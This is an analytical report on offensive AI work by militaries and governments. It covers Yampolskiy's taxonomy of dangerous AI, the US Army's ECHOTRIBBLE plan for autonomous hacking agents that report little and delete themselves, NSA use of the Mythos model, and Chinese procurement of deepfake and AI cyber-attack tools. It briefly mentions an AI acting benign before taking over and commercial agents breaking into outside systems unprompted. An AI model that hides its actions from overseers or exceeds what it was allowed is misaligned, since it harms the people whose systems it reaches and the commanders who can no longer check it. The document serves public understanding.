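# Offensive AI work inside military, government and company laboratories, and why outsiders see so little of it

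## What is hostile AI development, and who says it is already happening?

Hostile AI development is work on offensive AI, which its makers build or adapt to attack, spy on, deceive or disable an opponent's people, computers or equipment. Examples include a program that breaks into a rival's network and software that lets a drone pick its own target. A medical chatbot that gives bad advice does not count, however much harm it does, because nobody built it to do harm. Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian or defensive uses. A model that finds security holes can help people patch them or break in, so an outsider who examines only the software may be unable to tell what its makers wanted it for.

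Most current AI work starts from a model, a large mathematical function that developers fit to data so that it can produce text, code, images or commands. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running one takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, put the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. An unreleased model is one that a company has trained and uses or tests but has not made available to the public.

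Governments hide part of their AI work through classification. Officials mark information with a level (in the United States, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), and only people with a matching clearance and a need to know may see it. Governments store classified material on classified networks, which are kept separate from the public internet. Companies mostly rely on trade secrets, employment contracts and the choice not to publish.

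### Yampolskiy's table

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing and cause. The system can acquire its dangerous properties before or after deployment. The cause can be external (someone's deliberate act, a mistake or the system's surroundings) or internal (the system modifies itself). The two timings and four causes give eight categories, which Yampolskiy labels (a) to (h).

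| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | (a) cyber weapons, robot soldiers, sabotage by an insider | (c) bugs, badly chosen goals | (e) a finished AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (g) a self-improving system that comes to pursue its own goals |
| **After deployment** | (b) hackers or users turn a safe system to harm | (d) undetected faults, misread commands | (f) a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | (h) a superhuman system that acts benign for years, then takes over |

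Yampolskiy named robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main contents of cell (a), "on purpose, before deployment". He also included programmers, testers or janitors who sabotage someone else's project, hackers who alter code in progress, anyone who deliberately trains a system on unsafe data, and criminals who have software commit crimes to escape legal responsibility. He calls a system that its makers design to do harm "malevolent AI".

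He called this the most dangerous kind of AI and the hardest to defend against, mainly because a designer who wants to do harm can build in every other kind of fault as well. His second reason was a response to critics of AI safety research, who often say that the feared dangers are side effects of particular implementations and may never appear. That objection doesn't apply to a system designed to be dangerous. Once AI is widespread, he wrote, little can stop people from turning it to harm, at least until the law treats making malevolent AI as a crime.

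The argument about added faults sets an upper limit on the harm, but a ranking of dangers also requires estimates of how often anyone would try and how successful they would be. The argument also fits poorly with Yampolskiy's own leading example. A general who buys a drone swarm wants it to hit the enemy and otherwise obey, and regards everything else in the table as a defect. The person who would want every fault at once is a saboteur or a member of a doomsday cult, and such people rarely have the money to buy such systems. The answer to the sceptics is stronger, because someone can doubt every story about runaway machines and still accept that a cyber weapon does damage when it works exactly as its makers intended.

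Writers on AI risk have given little space to this cell of Yampolskiy's table. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) built on that table and, by March 2026, listed 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. It places 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it. Risks that people cause on purpose before deployment make up 2% of the total, compared with 18% for those that people cause on purpose afterwards. These figures count mentions, not likelihood or severity, and part of the gap probably comes from the method. The search left out frameworks that deal with a single sector, which would exclude any that deal only with military AI. Yampolskiy also classified systems by when they became dangerous, whereas the repository classifies risks by when they occur, so a weapon that somebody designs for harm and later fires can be counted as a risk after deployment.

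### Who might build it, and under what cover

A year later, in *Unethical Research* (2016), Yampolskiy and the independent researcher Federico Pistono listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create malevolent AI on purpose. The list starts with militaries, which might develop cyber weapons and robot soldiers to achieve dominance. Next are governments that want to establish hegemony, control people or take down other governments, and corporations that want a monopoly and will break the law to get it. The rest are villains out to take over the world, black-hat hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal people, psychopaths, criminals, people who take no care because they deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

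The paper describes its list as very far from comprehensive and gives no probabilities, so the order doesn't show which entries are more likely. But the first three differ from the rest in having money, staff and lawful ways to keep their work secret.

Pistono and Yampolskiy thought that last advantage important. They started from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Engineers who follow the rule can let outsiders look for faults in their code, a check that closed code lacks. Pistono and Yampolskiy added that intelligence agencies have tampered with closed software and hardware, sometimes without the makers' knowledge. They concluded that a group that wanted to build malevolent AI would find "ideal conditions" in closed development, where it could work almost unseen behind copyright,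 patents, industrial secrecy or "national security". (Patents fit poorly in this list, since an inventor normally has to publish the invention to get one.) They conceded that open code also has a drawback, because it lets people without much skill convert a safe system into a harmful one, and that they did not know how to prevent this.

This account of what secrecy permits is hard to fault, but it is nearly useless for spotting culprits because closed code has become the norm. Pistono and Yampolskiy welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit with more than $1 billion in pledges, as a promising step. According to Stanford HAI, by 2025 OpenAI was among the companies that no longer disclosed the training code, size or training data volume of several of their largest models, and developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without training code. Commercial rivalry is enough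 to explain most of this secrecy.

### Three claims in one

Most of this early writing looks ahead. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, a version for general readers in The Conversation, Yampolskiy told his audience to expect such attacks "in the future". Statements about the present are fewer and less precise. The 2015 paper treats existing drones and cyber weapons as purposefully dangerous AI. Another such statement is a picture caption in the World Economic Forum's reprint of Yampolskiy's popular article, titled *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*. The caption contrasts scientists' condemnation of autonomous weapons with "states actively developing malevolent artificial intelligence". Nothing in the article supports a phrase that strong. The headline is also misleading, since Pistono and Yampolskiy were building nothing and had withheld any non-obvious design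 details that might help someone with bad intentions.

The caption treats an autonomous weapon and a malevolent AI as the same thing. People who say that hostile AI is "already happening" may have any of three claims in mind:

1. States and companies develop AI for attack.
2. Their secret systems are well ahead of what the public knows.
3. Someone is building AI to harm people at large.

Claim 1 is the easiest to establish. A budget line, a contract or a minister's speech is enough if it names the purpose. Armed forces often have reasons to supply such evidence themselves, because they must ask legislatures for money and because a weapon can deter only adversaries who know about it. Dual-use work is harder to classify. A contract for "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery" could serve attack or defence, so it supports the claim only if other evidence shows that the buyer means to attack.

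To show that secret systems are well ahead, one would need to know what a secret system could do on a certain date and what the best publicly known system could do on the same date. Proof that a secret programme exists establishes neither, and even a large programme may lag behind the companies. Good evidence would be a declassified record with dates in it, or an insider's account of a specific result that outsiders reproduced only years later. Traces of far more compute than anyone has declared would also help, though they would show effort more than achievement. A lead isn't necessarily hostile, either. A company that spends some months testing an unreleased model is ahead of the public for those months, whatever it plans to do with the model.

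The claim about harm to people at large concerns intent, so it needs design papers that set out whom the system should hurt, or testimony from someone who worked on it. A terrible weapon does not meet that standard if its makers aimed it at an enemy army. A carelessly made weapon that spreads beyond its target, as computer worms have done, does not meet it either. A government that builds AI to watch and repress its own citizens is a harder case. Pistono and Yampolskiy would count it, since controlling people is one of the motives on their list. It fits better under claim 1, with the citizens as the opponent, unless the government aims to injure the population as such.

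Yampolskiy pointed out that whether an AI is "malevolent" depends on who is judging. He wrote that an AI the Islamic State built to enforce its version of Sharia law might work perfectly and look malevolent in the West, while one the West built to enforce liberal democracy might look malevolent to the Islamic State. "Offensive" is the safer word because it describes what a system is for and leaves open whether its cause is good.

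### Grades of evidence

Evidence about hidden work comes in five grades, and they fail in different ways.

- **Official statement.** A government or company speaks in its own name, in a speech, a press release or testimony. It has to answer for what it says, but it also chooses what to reveal, and it may exaggerate to frighten a rival or to win a budget.
- **Primary document.** Somebody produced the paper in the course of the work: a contract, a budget table, a leaked manual, or a procurement notice, which is a government body's published request for bids or published contract award. Such papers are usually the best evidence that a programme exists and what it is for. They are much weaker on whether the thing worked.
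- **Named witness.** A person puts a reputation, and sometimes a career, behind an account. Readers can ask what that person was in a position to see.
- **Anonymous source.** Readers have to trust a journalist's judgement of somebody whose motives they cannot examine.
- **Inference.** Someone reasons from a signature, an outward trace such as power use, buildings, purchases or hiring, or else from general premises about how armies and companies behave.

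The order is a rough guide. Several independent traces that support the same conclusion can be worth more than an official denial. A general premise with no evidence behind it is worth very little, and Yampolskiy's account of cell (a) rests partly on such a premise.

### Do militaries fund most AI researchers?

In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote, without giving a reference, that militaries fund a majority of AI researchers, and he offered this as the reason robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons dominate this category. Nobody seems to have counted AI researchers by who funds them, but several partial counts exist, and all of them are evidence against his claim.

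Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. For 2018 to 2022, public or non-profit bodies had funded 51% of the papers and large technology companies 10%, while the rest named no funder. The 51% includes papers funded by military agencies, science foundations, health institutes and charities, so militaries could have funded most of the papers only if they had funded nearly all of that 51%. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. Only 998 papers, about 15% of the total, named a type of funder. Of these, 85.5% had government money and 29.3% had corporate money, with some overlap.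 The government figure also combines civilian and military sources.

US award records separate the Department of Defense's AI spending from that of other agencies. Stanford HAI found that in 2024 the department accounted for 74.1% of the $810 million that federal agencies spent on AI through contracts and "other transaction agreements" (flexible deals outside the normal contracting rules). That share alone would seem to support Yampolskiy, but research money flows mainly through grants. Grants came to about $5 billion that year, and the department's share of them was 2.2%. Across all these awards, the department accounted for roughly 12% of the government's recorded AI spending.

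Companies mostly pay for their own AI research. US government statistics (NCSES, *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*) put company AI research in the United States at about $37.0 billion in 2022, of which the companies themselves paid for $33.4 billion. Military contracts can account for only part of the remaining $3.6 billion. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which industry produced 87 and universities produced one.

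These counts largely miss secret research, because people who do classified work seldom publish at conferences and secret contracts do not appear in public award data. China adds to the uncertainty. Stanford HAI cited an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, but this state money was not necessarily for military work. The premise is therefore almost certainly false of open research today, but there is no count of secret research to test it against.

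Yampolskiy's worry doesn't depend on armed forces employing most of the world's AI researchers. An armed force can build weapons with AI it buys from companies, and it has good reason to, since nine in ten notable models come from industry. Military budgets are also rising fast. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG, a little-known office that tests and develops autonomous drones, up from $225.9 million the year before, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). All of it is research and development money, though only $1 billion is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Congress may not appropriate the full amount, and part of it would go on the drones themselves. Even so, the request is more than two and a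 half times all the public AI spending that Stanford HAI recorded in the United States from 2013 to 2024.

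## What offensive AI work by the United States is on the public record?

The size of the Pentagon's drone request is public. Other American work on offensive AI has become known through a contest website, officials who would not give their names, and a letter to contractors that the Air Force suspended within a month. There is enough public evidence to assess four cases: an Army programme for AI agents that attack computer networks, the National Security Agency's use of a commercial model, the commercial models that run on classified military networks, and weapons that choose their own targets.

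### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command defends the US Army's computer networks and hacks into those of its opponents. Soldiers have done most of the hacking so far, but the command wants to hand some of it to AI agents under a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle reported the plan in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026), an article for The Intercept that drew on documents for potential contractors. In one of them, the command described tools "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" that could identify and neutralise "threats/targets".

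That wording would also fit a tool for clearing intruders out of the Army's own network, but according to Biddle, the command told bidders in a question-and-answer document that ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. It also said "neutralizing" could include disabling a threat, completely or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. The command gave these as examples, so there may be others. They are effects on computers and data, but shutting down a computer can also hurt people who depend on it.

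Much of the rest was already public. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence non-profit that runs the contest with the command's technology centre, had posted event pages and slides on its website. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, remarked that this was not a top-secret project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found most of the programme's aims and timetable in the public files, without seeing The Intercept's documents. The explicit statement about offence was not in the public files. It comes from the question-and-answer document, so readers depend on Biddle for it.

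The public files describe a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight". It should work in the cloud and on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In one example on the slides, the software starts from one laptop, looks for machines on the same network and produces a separate version of itself for each type it detects. The first event, held in Augusta, Georgia, on 24 June, drew 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Dakota State University and an Air Force cyber squadron.

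Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article, gives more detail on how the Army would control the agents. The Army could set triggers in advance that determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would report back as little as possible and remove themselves when they finished. Those features help an attacker avoid notice, but they would also leave Army commanders with little to examine if something went wrong.

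Pearl's description of the programme as still in its "whitepaper phase" was slightly out of date. Stanciuc found on CFIC's website that companies had submitted 65 white papers, five companies had presented their ideas between 6 and 8 October, and an assessment team had picked one. CFIC did not name the winner, and a contract was still to follow. The slides gave a date of around 23 November for a prototype, about six months after the start of work. That implies work was due to start in late May, a month before the event in Augusta, so the schedule had probably slipped before anyone chose a bid. A prototype six months after the choice would arrive in April 2027.

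These primary documents are the best evidence of purpose among the four cases, because the command was telling bidders what to build and had no obvious reason to mislead them. They are not evidence that the tool works, since nobody had built it yet. They also leave out the price, the model the agents would run on and who would approve a mission. The command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage.

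Three specialists who spoke to The Intercept worried mainly about that damage. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked what an agent would do on its way to a target. An adversary might have set up its control point inside an American water utility, and an agent that traced the adversary there could take the utility down too. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the US military, thought current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that tells a soldier when an action is a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called such systems "incredibly dangerous".

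All three based their reasoning on commercial agents, some of which have broken into outside organisations without being told to attack anything. The comparison is fair if the Army builds on similar models, which seems likely. But it can't show how well the Army's own restrictions would work, because the Army hasn't disclosed any for ECHOTRIBBLE.

### The command's public account of its agents

In public, the command talks mostly about defence. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from the command, presents AI as an aid to defensive operations, but it includes "counter-attack options" among the things a commander needs to see after an intrusion. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in August that humans were responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose" to take risks on their own behalf (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief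 reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*).

Eubank said more at an Army conference on 12 October, four days after the assessment team had picked its ECHOTRIBBLE bid. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that the command set up Task Force Lexington in April with nearly a dozen people, and that the task force had planned a whole cyber protection team of agents. The task force trains the agents, tests them in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and then gradually lets them into the Army's own network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before the two move on to another task. Eubank said none of the agents had strayed so far.

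At the same event the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, discussed Project Griffin, a contest for agents that defend Army networks. More than 100 companies had applied, and the Army had narrowed them to two. The Army was running two contests for cyber agents at nearly the same time, and Pugh publicly promoted the defensive one. Lawrence did not mention ECHOTRIBBLE in the report of the event.

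This is consistent with Eubank's statements, which described agents that already existed, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE was only a proposal. Eubank also listed "attacking a network" among the activities that the command's guardrails draw on, and spoke of reducing those guardrails step by step. But the safeguards Eubank described depend on a person checking each agent's work. That is feasible inside the Army's own network, but much harder when an agent is in an adversary's isolated system and reports back as little as possible. The public account of the defensive agents is therefore a poor guide to how the Army would control the offensive ones.

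### Mythos at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones. The AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model for fear of misuse, because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Whether the NSA uses Mythos in attacks is less clear than most headlines suggest.

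Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported on 19 April that the NSA was using an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, even though Pentagon leaders had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and were trying to remove its products. In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people who knew of the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

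Other outlets retold this story differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* presented the operations as under way. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, wrote that it was unclear whether the agency used the model in live operations. For Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, the open question was whether the engineers took part in live operations or only customised the model and set it up. According to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the Financial Times' sources did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations.

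These accounts mix up what the model does with what the engineers do. The NSA could run Mythos in a live attack with no Anthropic employee present, and six engineers could spend months adapting a model that the agency never uses outside a test. The remark that Mythos "would be useful" against Chinese or Iranian networks doesn't by itself show that anyone had used it that way.

An NSA spokesperson declined to confirm or deny the report, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, according to TechCrunch. Later reporting fits the claim that the agency had the model. In late June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

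The fullest account since then is an August New York Times article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials described tests of whether Mythos could hack into well-protected foreign networks.

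The evidence for the offensive purpose comes from at least two newspapers, but the people who described it were anonymous in both, and outsiders can't rule out that some of the same people spoke to both papers. Some of these sources also had reason to stress how powerful Mythos is, because they wanted to keep it. NSA officials were arguing inside the government that they needed it, and a recently departed senior official called giving it up "unilateral disarmament".

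The word "experimental" is also ambiguous. It could mean testing the model on a laboratory copy of a foreign network or on the real one, and the officials' account doesn't establish which took place. A successful test on a real network is a break-in, even if the agency calls it an experiment. The fairest reading is that the NSA has Mythos and is exploring its use for attack, and that its use in live operations is plausible but unproven.

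The limits on military use that Anthropic was seeking from the Pentagon in February did not cover breaking into foreign networks, though some readers saw a contradiction between the company's role and its push for limits. By the time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month, the company had reduced its demands to two. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons that humans did not ultimately control.

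On the record, NSA officials prefer to discuss tests. The agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models as part of a voluntary government testing programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). A US official also disclosed that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026).

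### Commercial models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements to put commercial frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Claude for Government, a version of Anthropic's public model, had been put on classified networks earlier and was running there when the company and the Pentagon fell out. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told The New York Times in May that the department had been wrong to rely so heavily on a single AI supplier and that agreements with other companies would fix this.

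Officials told the newspaper that nearly all the military systems that had used Claude for Government had switched to other frontier models by August. The officials had an interest in making the change look smooth, but the Air Force's letters suggest that it was difficult. In mid-July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them to "stand by". A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and insisted that the ban was absolute.

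Permission to run a model on a secret network shows little about how people use it, which might be to summarise maintenance reports or to plan an attack. The clearest known military use is in Maven, a Pentagon system that helps analyse intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. Maven included Anthropic's tools until the Pentagon removed them. A commercial model in a system for choosing bombing targets counts as offensive AI under almost any definition, even though its makers built it for general use.

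The public knows much less about the model's share of that work. Suggesting a target could mean sorting thousands of images so that an officer can look at the most likely ones, or producing a list that officers approve with little review. The New York Times reported that Maven suggested targets, but not how often people rejected its suggestions, which readers would need to know to distinguish between these two cases.

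Press reports have also described plans to train models on classified data, which would be a bigger change than installing them on classified networks. Running a model on a classified network doesn't change its weights (the numbers that determine its output), so even if users give it secret documents to summarise, outsiders can still test the same model in its commercial form. Training on secret material does change the weights. Because a model can reproduce parts of its training data, officials would have to treat the new version as secret too. Outsiders would then have to judge it by the commercial version, which might behave differently.

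Training on intelligence reports could make a model better at recognising a particular radar or following an agency's jargon without making it more capable in general, for example at reasoning or coding. The plans are mainly useful as a sign of where the gap between public and secret systems might grow. They are weaker evidence than a contract, and they do not show that anyone has trained such a model.

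### Weapons that choose targets

The autonomous weapons that worry most critics select and attack targets without a further human decision. The United States publishes a good deal about its spending on autonomy but much less about how many of its weapons would operate this way.

The largest figure is the $54.6 billion request for the drone office DAWG. Nearly all of it lies outside the base budget, so the request is better evidence of ambition than of available funding. It also doesn't show how much would be spent on weapons that choose targets. A budget line for "autonomous" systems can pay for a drone that picks out a vehicle and destroys it, but also for one that only flies itself home when it loses its radio link, and for airframes and engines that involve no AI.

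The Pentagon's AI strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge, Agent Network and Ender's Foundry. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai says they aim to integrate and test models faster and to use intelligence faster. The name Swarm Forge suggests groups of drones, but it doesn't establish what the project is building. According to The New York Times, the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA have already spent billions on AI, partly for weapons that could work with less human control and partly for testing networks and even nuclear codes against AI attack. The newspaper did not say how much went to weapons.

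The organisation of the armed forces is changing too. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reported that on 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general, and a study under Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Former defence officials told The Intercept that the plans were ripe for waste and fraud. A Senate committee also voted 18 to nine to advance a draft bill that could create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which covers military affairs. Congress could still remove that provision.

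Claims about performance need more caution. Bot Mutiny reported that the Pentagon's AI chief had credited Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, with helping to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. If the figures are right, people and software together can produce strikes at that rate, but "helping" could cover anything from drafting messages to choosing the targets. The official also had an interest in promoting the programme. His office told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that it had filled only three of the ten posts on its responsible AI team.

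The dispute with Anthropic adds more indirect evidence. Hegseth refused the company's condition on autonomous weapons, and pointed out that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses the missiles it makes. This shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open, but it does not prove that anyone planned to put Claude in charge of a weapon. A government may reject a supplier's veto on principle, even over something it doesn't want to do.

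### What the cases mean for the three claims

The public evidence shows that the United States develops AI for attack. ECHOTRIBBLE alone is enough to establish this, because the Army told bidders in writing that it wanted the tool mainly for offence. There is also good evidence that AI companies are involved, though the most revealing detail, the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, comes from anonymous sources.

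The same cases are mild evidence against the claim that secret systems are well ahead of what the public knows. The NSA is among the most likely places for a secret American lead in hacking, yet its officials fought to keep Mythos, a model made by Anthropic. "Panic set in" when the Pentagon realised that it had barred itself from using Mythos, according to a former official. Officials with a much better secret system would have had less reason to panic. The NSA was not the model's only user, since Anthropic had opened it to 150 organisations in 15 countries by June, The Decoder reported. To show how quickly the Pentagon gets new AI, an anonymous official cited a Google Gemini model that it had adopted within four days of its commercial release, which still put the Pentagon behind Google's customers.

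This argument applies better to general-purpose models than to specialised tools. The NSA could depend on Mythos to find flaws and still exploit them with secret software that no company can match. Officials might also want a commercial model because it is cheaper or easier to share with allies. So the evidence makes a large secret lead in frontier models less likely but does not rule out a narrower one.

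The targets in the documents and the officials' accounts are adversaries' computers and military objectives. None of the four cases supports the claim that someone is building AI to harm people at large. Harm to Anderson's water utility would be serious, but it would result from poor control of an agent the Army had built to hit other targets.

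## What is known about offensive AI work in China and other states?

Outsiders learned of ECHOTRIBBLE from papers that told companies what the US Army wanted to buy. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes thousands of such papers, and they are the best public evidence of what it wants from AI. Outsiders learn about the use of AI in Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hacking mostly from technology and security companies that catch the hackers at work.

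### What the Chinese military asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected these from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

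"AI-related" here includes data collection and hardware that might run AI, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

The PLA's requests about deception are the most explicit. In one, it asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather material in at least ten languages into a searchable library, swap faces and heads in videos, and generate whole scenes with sound. A deepfake is a fake video, image or recording that looks or sounds real. Another request was for a language model that would collect information from across the internet and analyse people as targets for influence. The PLA also asked for tools to detect deepfakes, so part of this work is defensive. But one request was for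 portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, where the likely audience is people China already governs.

Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the early steps of finding, identifying and tracking a target. It wanted software that could recognise submarines from sonar data, spot camouflaged people and help missiles distinguish a target from its background. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Much of this is closer to the Pentagon's Maven than to a weapon that chooses its own targets. Probasco and colleagues interpreted the space-related requests cautiously because the Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection.

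The evidence on hacking is thinner. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA intends to adopt advanced capabilities for offensive cyber operations, but most of the cyber requests they describe are for defence. The closest to an attack tool is an "active cyber defense" platform that would lure intruders into decoys, trace them to their origin and take other aggressive countermeasures. Another request was for AI that tests encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers infer that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages, but engineers also test old ciphers for harmless reasons, such as checking that a new testing tool works. The researchers also say they cannot be sure that all the cyber requests involve AI.

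CSET acknowledges the larger limits, which are that the collection contains no classified documents and that a request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Readers also have to trust CSET, because the requests are no longer online and the study omits references to individual documents, citing their sensitivity.

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes these notices to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry. If so, the notices are a poor guide to its most secret work, which it can give to suppliers it already knows.

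### Who won the contracts

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won the most contracts, 92, followed by China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes radars and command systems, with 90. Seven universities with close ties to the defence industry won 114 between them. But 243 of the 338 organisations were firms that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state companies or the research institutions. Among these firms, iFlytek Digital won the most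 contracts, 20, including one for translating speech and one for a decision-support system. State companies won larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for the firms that reported no state ownership.

The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million over two years, a small sum for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. By Stanford HAI's count, the Pentagon spent about $600 million on AI contracts in 2024 alone. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions of AI and neither includes secret contracts. Still, it suggests that the public notices capture only a small part of what China spends on military AI, unless China spends surprisingly little.

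McFaul and colleagues write that their data almost certainly underestimate the full scope of the PLA's purchases and that they cannot claim the data are representative. They also warn that Chinese companies often have opaque ownership, so many of the apparently independent firms probably have indirect ties to the state.

An award is better evidence than a request because it shows that a supplier agreed to do the work, but it doesn't show that the supplier delivered anything useful.

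### The Anhui notice

One notice from March 2025 is closer to offensive work than the cyber requests in the larger study. In it, a military unit in Anhui, a province in eastern China, sought a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models.

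This primary document proves that a Chinese military unit wanted a large language model to take part in attacks on computers, at least in training, and was willing to use a commercial model for this.

The notice doesn't prove that the unit wanted to use the software on an enemy. The product's name, "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", suggests a tool for training staff. Defenders need a convincing attacker to practise against, and an AI attacker used only on a training range would fit every phrase that McFaul and Bresnick quote. The US Army's explicit statement about ECHOTRIBBLE is stronger evidence of purpose.

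The notice also cannot show that China has a finished capability. Outsiders would need to know whether a company won the contract, whether the range worked, and how the software performed against an unfamiliar real network. Practice networks are usually simpler than real ones, and a failed attack on one carries no risk of a police investigation. But a unit with a good AI attacker on its range could try it on a real target without publishing another notice.

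McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their data offer "limited visibility" into the PLA's offensive cyber capabilities. They were also arguing for tighter controls on American chips, shortly before a US House committee was due to discuss the subject in April 2026. This advocacy is a reason to question how typical their examples are, but not to doubt that the notice exists.

### Military demand for DeepSeek

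Several researchers have found the same interest in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of its purchases.

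In October 2025 Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival family of models from Alibaba. Two dozen tenders and patents described attempts to build drones that could recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. The review overlaps with Jamestown's investigation, since Jamestown gave Reuters its report in advance and both drew on the PLA's tenders. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

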